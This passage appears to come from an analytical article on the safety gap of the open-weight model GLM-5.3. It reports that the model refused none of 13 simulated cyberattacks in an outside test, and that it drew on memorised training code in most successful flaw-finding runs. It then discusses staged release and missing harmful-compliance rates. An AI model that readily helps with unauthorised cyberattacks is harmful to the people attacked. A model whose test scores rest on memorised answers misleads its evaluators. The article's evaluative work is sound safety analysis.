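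An outside test soon suggested that the refusals left in the weights were weak. Irregular ran the official release of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

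For tasks like these, GLM-5.3 resembles the hypothetical model that never refused, so removing its safeguards would change little. It refuses some other requests, so it may still have a considerable safety gap in other subjects. The lack of refusals may be partly intentional, because Z.ai wanted the model to help with authorised security testing. Giving it the same tasks once with evidence of permission and once with an openly criminal purpose would show whether it distinguishes authorised from criminal use.

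In a separate test, Irregular had the model look for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. This sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes only supported what it had already found. Tests based on public code may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

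The staged release gave defenders a short head start and let Z.ai watch how its vetted security partners used the model. Those partners had little reason to misuse it, so Z.ai couldn't learn from them what a misuser would get from the published weights. Z.ai's model card reports detailed capability scores but not how often the model complies with harmful requests, either as released or with its safeguards removed. A developer needs those rates before publication, while it can still decide to keep the weights private.
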